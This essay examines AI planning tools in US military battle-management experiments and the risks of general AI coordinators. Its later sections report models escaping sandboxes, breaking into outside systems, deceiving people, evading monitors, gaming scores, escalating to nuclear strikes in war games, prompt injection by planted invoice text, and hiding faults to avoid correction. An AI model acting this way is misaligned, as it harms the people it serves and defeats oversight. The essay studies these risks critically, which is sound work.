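The second experiment, in July 2025, tested software for choosing weapons. Six companies and a military team built programs that read an order to destroy a target and ranked the available ways of doing it. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that an attack may need an intelligence plane, a data link and weapons on two aircraft, and that finding them all is slow. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the crews also had to consider Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber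 operations. The crews tried the software in 45-minute simulations, often with the programmers sitting next to them.

The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude, who said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That makes the software about 400 times as fast per course of action. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the software made recommendations only 16 times faster. The two figures probably measure different things, such as the speed of the software's raw output and the time until a battle manager had an answer.

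Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. For instance, a plan might send an aircraft with an ordinary camera, rather than radar, to watch a target under thick cloud, and someone who hadn't read the forecast would not notice the mistake.

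DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that the programs produced some wrong answers because the Air Force hadn't given them any weather data. A battle manager would have considered the weather without being told to. The programs had the same weakness as the fuel solver that had no field for overflight permissions.

About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. Roughly two-thirds of the company's errors therefore had the same cause. Such an error is easy to fix once someone has found it, but until then it can invalidate many options at once. For example, if 300 options for a target all rely on a camera that can't see through cloud, none of them will work when cloud covers the target.

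### The software that beat the battle managers

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software had to build complete courses of action. Seven teams took part again, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The operators had one hour to solve them.

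The US military's news service, DVIDS, published the results in January 2026. The software could produce a course of action in less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

This compares the best of seven tools with typical people, and the Air Force didn't publish scores for the other six tools or for the best human crew. Picking the tool with the highest score also tends to exaggerate how good it is, because some of that score may be luck. Suppose each of seven tools gets 80% of its options right in the long run. If judges score 20 options from each, the highest score will be about 91% on average. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but it may account for a few points of it. It is reasonable to focus on the best tool, since a buyer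 would choose that one. The Air Force could find out how good it is by giving it and the best human crew a new set of problems.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately put the human participants under pressure and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally use, because certifying new software for classified networks can take months.

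Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of documents in advance, covering missile and jammer statistics and the commander's goals. People often forgot or misremembered the details. The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form its program could use. Some of the 97% therefore reflects work by programmers who had time to prepare. A third group, with the same cleaned data in a searchable form but no AI, would have shown how much of the gap came from better planning rather than better access to the facts.

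The test is still meaningful even though the problems were unfamiliar, because junior staff in a real war would also face weapons they barely know. People who get half their options wrong under such conditions need help.

The scoring is harder to assess. The official account doesn't explain who judged the options, what made one valid or whether the judges knew which came from software. It also doesn't give the number of options, so 97% could mean 32 out of 33 or 3,200 out of 3,300. Project Bluebird measured how closely its examiners agreed, but the Air Force has published no such check. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that security rules and limited disclosure make it hard to tell how mature planning systems are in general.

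The problems were also quite bounded. The documents included the chance that each weapon would defeat a given target, which a planner in a real war would often have to guess. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people added it by hand as closed airfields or delays. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but giving a language model a fixed set of verified facts is a well-known way to prevent them. The experiment doesn't show how the tools would handle information missing from the documents, such as a letter from a foreign ministry.

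The operators were enthusiastic but measured. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. The published scores cover only the options, although the most useful measure would be the quality of the plans people finally chose with the software's help.

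### The orchestrator

The Air Force began combining the tools in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used three programs from different teams. One program recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces and produced a course of action. The Air Force Research Laboratory connected them with software it calls an orchestrator.

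The orchestrator appears to be an interface, although its name suggests an AI in charge of the others. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a common way for the programs to exchange data and definitions, with a single screen for operators whichever company's software is running. Her account of the next experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, calls it "a government-owned software interface". Neither account mentions the orchestrator setting goals, interpreting unfamiliar messages or resolving conflicts between programs. The Air Force had already fixed the order of the decisions in its Transformational Model. The orchestrator therefore does one part of a coordinator's work, which is passing results to the next program in a form it can read.

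A shared interface reduces the number of connections needed between programs. If seven teams each offer one program for each of three successive decisions, linking every program directly to every program at the next stage would take 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 connections. With a shared interface, each of the 21 programs needs only one connection. The government can also replace a weak program without rebuilding the rest. Because it owns the interface, no company can lock it into a closed system.

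The interface passes on mistakes as well as correct answers, so the second program may choose an excellent weapon for something that the first should never have recommended attacking. As with long plans, errors compound. If three programs in a chain are each right 97% of the time, the chain is right 91% of the time. Across all 13 battle management decisions, the figure would fall to 67%, unless people or other programs caught some of the errors.

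The evidence from MASH is thin so far. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's report that data analysis was continuing and that early trends again showed much faster decisions. One battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten minutes per task. If the MASH programs were as fast as those of 2025, people's work must take up most of those ten minutes, and faster software would save hardly any time.

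The July 2026 experiment came closest to logistics. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) invited companies to build software for the decision "Posture and Sustain Assets", which concerns positioning forces and keeping them supplied. The programs had to find gaps, weigh trade-offs and assess countermoves. Participants could receive up to $36,000 each, and the laboratory wanted to evaluate their ideas, not buy finished software. A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* instead describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, so supply may have been only part of the event.

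During the simulation, the organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may attack. This tested adaptability better than a fixed set of documents would have. But Henley's account includes no figures for speed or accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the programs performed.

### Who reads 6,000 options?

The speed of the software creates a new job for people. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in the second experiment. This took an hour. Each tool therefore produced about 300 options per problem. If a battle manager spends one minute on each option, reading them all takes five hours per problem:

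| Options read for each problem | Time for one problem | Time for 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 30 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| 300 | 5 hours | 100 hours |

The Air Force would need 100 people working without a break, each spending a minute per option, to read one tool's 6,000 options within the hour. A minute is not long to check a plan for the kind of subtle error that Claude described. If the tool with 70% valid recommendations produced 6,000 of them, 1,800 would be invalid. An error rate similar to people's is much less reassuring when there are so many more options to check.

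The tools ranked their options according to the commander's intent, the military term for a statement of what an operation should achieve. A battle manager can then read the top three options for each problem and finish all 20 problems in an hour. If the ranking is good, the manager loses little by skipping the rest.

A ranking can also put the plans with the worst mistakes first. Suppose 90% of 300 options for an airstrike are valid, but the other 30 leave out a refuelling aircraft that the route requires. The faulty options use fewer aircraft, so a program that rewards economy will rank them first. A battle manager who reads the top ten will see ten plans with the same flaw, and may be reassured that they agree. This can happen whenever a program searches for the highest score, because it favours plans whose required resources it has underestimated. A plan checker could reject any route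 longer than the aircraft's range before the ranking begins, but it would need a rule for each kind of mistake.

Rankings also hide how the program weighs one goal against another. Suppose plan A takes two hours and has a 10% chance of losing an aircraft, while plan B takes three hours and has a 2% chance. If the program counts each percentage point of risk as 5 minutes of delay, plan A scores 120 + 50 = 170 minutes and plan B scores 180 + 10 = 190, so plan A ranks first. If it counts each point as 10 minutes, the totals are 220 for plan A and 200 for plan B, and the order is reversed. The commander should make this judgement about lives and time, but cannot do so if the screen shows only the order.

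Better displays would help. A program could group similar plans and show the best of each group, so that the top ten aren't all the same plan with different take-off times. It could show how the ranking changes when risk is given more weight. It could also include a few random lower-ranked plans to help people notice errors in the ranking. In the second experiment, the tools' rankings often came with reasons, and a battle manager told DefenseScoop that they helped the crew use both its own knowledge and the software's. But a fluent explanation for a bad plan could make automation bias worse.

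Ranking also affects how much control humans have over a decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that a human "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a human "on the loop" only makes the final decision after the computer has made and prioritised all the recommendations. (Other people use "on the loop" for software that acts unless a supervisor stops it.) Both of Ohlund's arrangements require human approval, but if a commander reads only ten of 300 options, the software has in practice rejected the other 290.

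The Space Force seems to want more AI in its planning. Colonel Jonathan McCall told Host (2026, *Could Microservices Help the Space Force Make Faster, Better Quality Decisions?*) that machines could monitor the screens and headsets that operators now follow themselves, then offer a set of options. This would relieve people who currently watch as many as six screens, but it would also leave them with less independent knowledge for judging whether an important option was missing.

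### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The DASH tools help with decisions during a battle, while Thunderforge is for the larger plans that senior headquarters make beforehand. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, Thunderforge combines a data-sharing system called Lattice, from the defence company Anduril, with language models from Microsoft and Scale AI. The first users were to be the American headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

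Much of this planning is logistics. Staff need to know which units are ready, how much weight the bridges and ports can take, and where the ammunition and spare parts are. They may spend hundreds of hours collecting this information from old computer systems that don't work together. Thunderforge is meant to help them draft plans and test the alternatives in simulated wargames. Breaking Defense expected the language models to pull key details from written reports and write drafts for staff officers to review. Thunderforge is the closest of the American projects described here to a general coordinator, because it would read messy material, connect it to other tools and help turn the results into a plan.

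The announcement described a prototype that the companies had yet to build, so it contained no results. Scale AI promised that the tools would be "always under human oversight", but that phrase doesn't specify what people would check. If a language model misread a bridge's limit of 18 tons as 80, the plan would send tanks across it and the wargames would show them crossing safely. An officer who reviewed only the finished plan might never see the original figure.

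Agent Network is newer and broader. The Pentagon announced it on June 25, 2026, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, with the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. MeriTalk reports that the network will connect AI agents with military users to analyse data, recommend courses of action and speed up work that now requires people to coordinate several systems by hand. Units would use agents from a shared network instead of building their own. The first uses concern military decisions and "predictive targeting".

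Officials say that people will supervise the agents and that human judgement will remain central to every targeting decision. They have explained much less about how the network of agents will be organised. It could have one agent in charge of the others, an interface like the Air Force's orchestrator, or agents that find each other without a central coordinator, as in the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe. If a central agent misunderstood something, the error could affect every part of a plan. In a network with no central agent, it might be difficult to find out which agent had made a mistake.

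The launch report includes no performance results either. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), published three days later, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. In DASH, software reached the same goal of options within seconds in 2025, and the people who had to check its work became the bottleneck.

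### Removing safeguards before building new ones

The Pentagon has been removing some of its own rules to make such projects easier. Its AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the Pentagon is removing old safeguards faster than it is building replacements. They consider many of the removals overdue, but object that the department hasn't added enough evaluators, testing facilities or legal staff. In May it increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each of the eight released a new model every three months and the department adopted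 them all, it would have to evaluate one about every 11 days.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made reliable and controllable AI one of its four main aims. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or funding to that aim, and that it repeated the demand for deployment within a month.

Kane and Chaudhry also explain why testing a system once is no longer enough. The Pentagon could test a narrow system and then use it for years, because it did one job and stayed the same. A general model does many jobs, and its developer keeps changing it. A planning tool that passed its tests in March may run on a different model by June, with different mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry support their case with figures for how often models invent facts. These come from a 2025 benchmark and are a poor guide to today's models, but the need to retest after each change doesn't depend on them.

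The scale of use makes the problem more urgent. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the checking, but at that pace a recurring error could affect many targets before anyone noticed it.

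Delay also has drawbacks. DASH used approximate data partly because certifying software for classified networks takes so long, which made the experiments less realistic. A safeguard that keeps new tools away from real data can also prevent testers from learning how the tools behave with it. Waiving such a rule for a supervised trial is much easier to defend than waiving it for use in war. Claude made a similar distinction after the second experiment, saying that two weeks of programming was enough for a trial but a real system would take longer.

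Demonstrations could have addressed some of the criticism. The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' progress.

The DASH experiments suggest how the Air Force could test new models faster without reducing the amount of testing. It already has realistic problems, experienced battle managers and an interface that lets it swap one program for another. It could keep some of the problems secret and run each new model on them within the 30 days, with judges who don't know whether a plan came from a person or a program. It would have to add new problems regularly, or companies would learn to tailor their software to the old ones.

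## How general models behave when given authority

In the DASH experiments, software wrote the plans and people decided which ones to use. A general model that could also carry out its plans might cause harm that plan-quality scores would not show. The relief agency that has to get 200 generators to a flooded coast by Friday faces four separate risks.

### Four risks in one relief operation

The coordinator might pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the agency scores it by the percentage of orders that arrive on time, and each generator is a separate order. If 180 will arrive by Friday and 20 will be late, the score is 90%. The coordinator could raise its score to 100% by canceling the 20 late orders, but then 20 clinics would never get a generator.

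AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw a real model behave similarly during a test of its hacking skills. A mistake in the set-up had made the test impossible to pass. The model kept trying to cheat, and went outside AISI's systems to try to reach the infrastructure that ran the test, though it did no damage. A coordinator given an impossible deadline would be in much the same position.

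Someone might also mislead the coordinator through the messages it reads. For example, a thief could send an invoice containing a sentence that tells the AI to deliver the next shipment to a different warehouse. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it may treat that sentence as an order from its owner. A conventional route planner can receive a false address, but it can't make this mistake.

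Hostile instructions can then spread from one agent to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with up to a million simulated agents, in which a single hostile image eventually compromised the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million agents and 30 would reach a billion.

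Models have become harder to attack. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. But they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, and a thief trying to divert a shipment of generators may well be willing to spend several hours doing the same.

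An honest mistake by the coordinator can also spread to the narrow systems. Suppose a notice says a bridge will close on 6/7, meaning 7 June, and the coordinator reads it as 6 July. The route planner then sends trucks across the closed bridge, the fuel program supplies depots along that road, and the scheduling program books drivers for it. The three plans are consistent, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Park and colleagues describe a similar problem in military planning, where a wrong early assessment of the enemy undermines every manoeuvre based on it.

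Messages can also become less accurate as agents pass them on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The model is old and some of the rewrites were deliberately humorous, so a delivery order for generators would probably stay more accurate. Putting the number of generators in a fixed field that no agent rewrites would be safer still.

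The remaining risk comes from agents with different owners. For example, two relief agencies might each need 30 trucks in a town that has 60. If each agency's agent tries to reserve 45 in case some fall through, the faster agent gets 45 and the slower one gets 15. One agency then has 15 idle trucks while the other is 15 short. Each agent has acted sensibly for its owner, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

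### When separately owned agents meet

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. Two shipping agents could clash in the same way if one treated a port booking as the time to reach the gate and the other treated it as the time to start unloading.

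Hammond and colleagues expect such misunderstandings to become less common as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about agents whose owners want different things, because more capable agents may pursue those conflicting interests more effectively. In tests they describe, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery and a pasture. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. Relief agencies that share a port or a fuel depot could have the same problem.

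Agents may also cooperate when they shouldn't. If two trucking companies let AI set their prices, the programs may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, because both companies earn more that way. The relief agency would then pay more for its trucks, and it might be hard to prove that either company intended this.

### Crisis simulations

Researchers have studied models with military authority mainly by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each simulation, copies of one language model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Every day, each country could choose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion,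 a cyberattack or no conflict.

All five models in the study escalated to some extent, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are far behind today's. One of the five was a raw version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The researchers analysed it separately because they did not consider it representative of models that people would deploy.

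Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from it, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of all-out nuclear war. No model gave in or withdrew.

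GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. Payne suggests that safety training may have made the model reluctant to escalate without ruling out escalation entirely, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

The game encouraged escalation. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also had no human players for comparison. The results therefore show that these models would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded escalation, but not that they would recommend using them to a real government. The study included only 21 games, so the differences between models are uncertain.

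*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models respected the laws of war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulated air conflicts between six countries. Possible actions included striking military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and "dual-use" targets such as ports, railway stations and bridges on supply routes.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian targets struck per simulation | Average dual-use targets struck per simulation |
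|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The models clearly did not choose targets at random. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days would take 252 actions, and 5 of the 30 possible actions were strikes on civilian targets, so random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes per simulation. But international law forbids deliberately attacking a hospital even once. Estimated civilian casualties per strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test could have missed the worst behaviour.

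Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the options strikes may have influenced these results. The study also lacks a human baseline. Its most useful finding for a buyer is that models can behave very differently in the same situation. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how much harm a system tolerates, even if its instructions stay the same.

### From missiles to generators

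The rate of nuclear strikes in a game is almost no help in predicting how often a coordinator that moves generators would mishandle a delivery, because it has no missiles and no enemy to defeat. The beer game and the vending simulations are much closer to its work. But GPT-5.2's response to deadlines matters for logistics, where almost every job has one. A coordinator might respect the limits on drivers' hours early in a job and ignore them as the deadline approaches. Testers could check for this by giving it the same problem with a week, a day and an hour left.

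Military supply is closer to the simulations because an enemy is watching. Trucks carrying ammunition towards a border could be routine restocking or preparation for an attack. In Payne's games, chance sometimes made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. If a mistake in units of measurement made a supply coordinator send 4,000 tons of ammunition instead of 400, the enemy would see a huge convoy without knowing it was a mistake.

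Drinkall's dual-use targets also matter for logistics, because relief agencies depend on the same bridges and ports that armies attack. A coordinator with access to both military and relief plans could detect that striking a bridge would cut off a hospital's supplies, but it would protect the bridge only if its goals gave the hospital enough weight.

### Exceeding permissions and recognising tests

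In the summer of 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed several incidents in which models went far beyond their permissions. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explains that all of them happened during tests of hacking skills. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. An outside evaluator mistakenly gave other models internet access, and they entered real organisations' systems. In AISI's own tests, where internet access was intentional, models tried to deceive real people. The people in charge took at least several days to notice each incident, and months to notice some.

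These models lacked some of the safeguards on public versions, and their task was to hack something, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a supply coordinator would break its rules. They do show that a model can treat a limit as an obstacle to its task. A coordinator that couldn't book a truck with its own account might use a manager's instead.

Fable 5.2 became too cautious when it recognised the vending simulation, but a model can also suspect a test when its actions are real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that in AISI's most serious case, Claude Mythos at first ruled out causing real harm. It then attacked a real software project while wavering over whether it was in a simulation, and carried on even after concluding that the consequences were real. A model coordinating supplies could similarly mistake a real shortage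 for an exercise.

Newer models have done much better on some measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour with serious consequences as low. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

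AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports even more suspicion in AISI's own test, where a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that its behaviour might be under test. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

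Models usually write down their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, explains that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that the best earlier model could solve would take the student 6 minutes. A coordinator with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision and leave no reasoning for a supervisor to check.

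AISI also asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. But in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

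These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured how often the model broke its limits and AISI measured how well it could do so when asked. Mythos 5.2 seems much less inclined than Mythos 5 to exceed its permissions, but it is better than earlier models at avoiding detection when it tries.

### Why a coordinator might resist correction

Some researchers fear that such behaviour could grow into a lasting effort to escape human control. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of his November lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano (2026) warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and nobody could stop them. Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, sits on the board of the OpenAI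 Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

He argues that training, which rewards models for high scores, produces models that pursue those scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Developers can penalise cheating, but models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

A supply coordinator could learn to resist correction in this way without any desire for power. Suppose training gives it one point for each delivery, and it can make 100 a day. If it reports a fault in its plan at noon, a dispatcher will halt it and it will lose 50 points, which it can avoid by hiding the fault. A penalty of 200 points for hiding a fault would deter this if monitors caught more than a quarter of hidden faults. But if they caught only a fifth, the average penalty would be 40 points, so hiding a fault would still gain the coordinator 10 points, and more if it got better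 at hiding them.

Christiano expects AI research to speed up as AI automates more of it, and thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. People might then be unable to stop agents that had learned to avoid correction. If those agents also controlled fuel, trucks and warehouses, they would directly control things people need to survive.

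The evidence supports the early steps of this argument better than the last one. Models have cheated, deceived people and exceeded their permissions. But according to the summary published with the lectures, the Hugging Face incident lacked two features of a takeover attempt: the models did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take full control. It is uncertain whether more capable models would develop that ambition.

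Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply a probability, so any estimate of the risk is a personal judgement. His own is roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real risk is much lower, but still considers it exceptionally high even with realistic government policies.

### How well the replies hold up

A supporter of general coordinators could reply that they don't need much authority. If the relief agency's coordinator had been able to change routes but not cancel orders, it couldn't have improved its score by abandoning 20 clinics. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives a reason to expect such limits to help, since an agent with more access can do more harm if it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions.

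A limit is reliable only if software enforces it, because a model can ignore or misread a written rule. People also have to set the limit correctly, and the evaluator who accidentally gave models internet access did not. Even then, the limit may leave a gap. If the coordinator can spend up to $10,000 per order without approval, it can place 50 orders of $9,900 each and spend $495,000. A daily limit would close that gap but might also stop the coordinator from chartering a ship in an emergency, the kind of unexpected problem the agency wanted a general AI to handle.

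Removing all authority to act wouldn't remove the risk either, because people may defer too readily to the AI's advice, a tendency called automation bias that Rivera and colleagues also warn about. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI can fail in conditions unlike those it was tested in, and that such failures can be hard to detect. Bounded authority is still the best of the replies, because it can reduce the damage from all four risks without anyone first having to determine the model's goals.

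Another reply is that newer models behave better, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's test is large and encouraging. But the result could be misleading if the models suspected they were being tested. To take invented figures, a model might suspect a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and break the rules in 2% of those, or about 19. If it broke the rules in 30% of the other 40, or 12, its overall rate would be 3.1%, but in real use it might break them ten times as often. A test could also overstate the real rate. Developers could learn more by checking records of real work for the same kinds of violation.

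Finally, human coordinators also fail. They misread dates, fall for fraudulent invoices and hide their mistakes from managers. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently reliable AI could be better than people at taking in large amounts of information, considering many possible outcomes and judging its own uncertainty. Whether AI does better may depend on the task. In the third DASH experiment, the best software produced valid plans about twice as often as people did. But in a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, cited by Payne, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

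People and a shared AI can fail in very different patterns, even with the same error rate. Suppose 20 depots receive a notice about a bridge closure. In one system, each depot has its own dispatcher, who has a 5% chance of misreading the notice. In the other, a single AI coordinator with the same chance of error instructs every depot.

| | 20 independent dispatchers | One AI coordinator |
|---|---|---|
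| Average number of depots that get it wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one gets it wrong | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 get it wrong | Almost zero | 5% |

If one depot makes a mistake, its neighbours can lend it trucks, but if all 20 do, none can help the others. The agency might therefore prefer the dispatchers, even though at least one of them would make a mistake much more often. Human mistakes can also spread widely, as when a technician's faulty router installation in Arkansas disrupted air traffic control across the country. The number of systems that depend on a single decision can matter as much as whether a person or an AI makes it.

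## Proposed rules for human oversight

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision warning systems on the two aircraft issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

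The Boeing's pilots obeyed the system. According to the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), one of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the command to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed their warning systems. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if the warning systems hadn't reacted. The Boeing would have stayed level because the controller had given it no new instruction.

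| Tupolev's crew follows | Boeing's crew follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | The controller | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level |
| The warning system | The warning system | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends |
| The warning system | The controller | Tupolev climbs, Boeing stays level |
| The controller | The warning system | Both descend |

### Who takes precedence

The two crews had learned different rules. The Boeing's operator had based its training on clear American guidance about the warning system, whereas the Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as a more important protection than the system. The international rules didn't settle the matter, because one of them left pilots free to use their best judgement. Training guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had advised pilots since 1997 to follow the warning system when it conflicted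 with a controller, as the agency pointed out after the crash (ICAO, 2002), but not everyone had to follow that guidance.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an earlier warning, a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 in which a controller's instruction conflicted with the system's command and a crew flew the opposite way to that command. The aircraft missed each other, but people were injured. Investigators published their report on the incident 11 days after the Überlingen crash.

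ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow the warning system immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never fly in the direction opposite to the one it indicates. Under ICAO (2003), warnings that the aircraft is about to stall, hit the ground or meet a dangerous change in the wind take precedence over the system's alerts.

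The rule also sets when authority returns to the controller. Under CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British copy of the European rule, a controller who hears that a pilot is following the system must not try to change that aircraft's path. The controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre, and resumes responsibility only after acknowledging the crew's report that they are returning to their clearance.

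The warning system has far less information about the traffic than a controller does, but it takes precedence because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and a controller may not know that it has issued a command. There is also no time for discussion, since commands usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to ICAO guidance. Some pilots still ignore the commands or do the opposite, according to the same guidance, so pilots need training even when the rule is clear.

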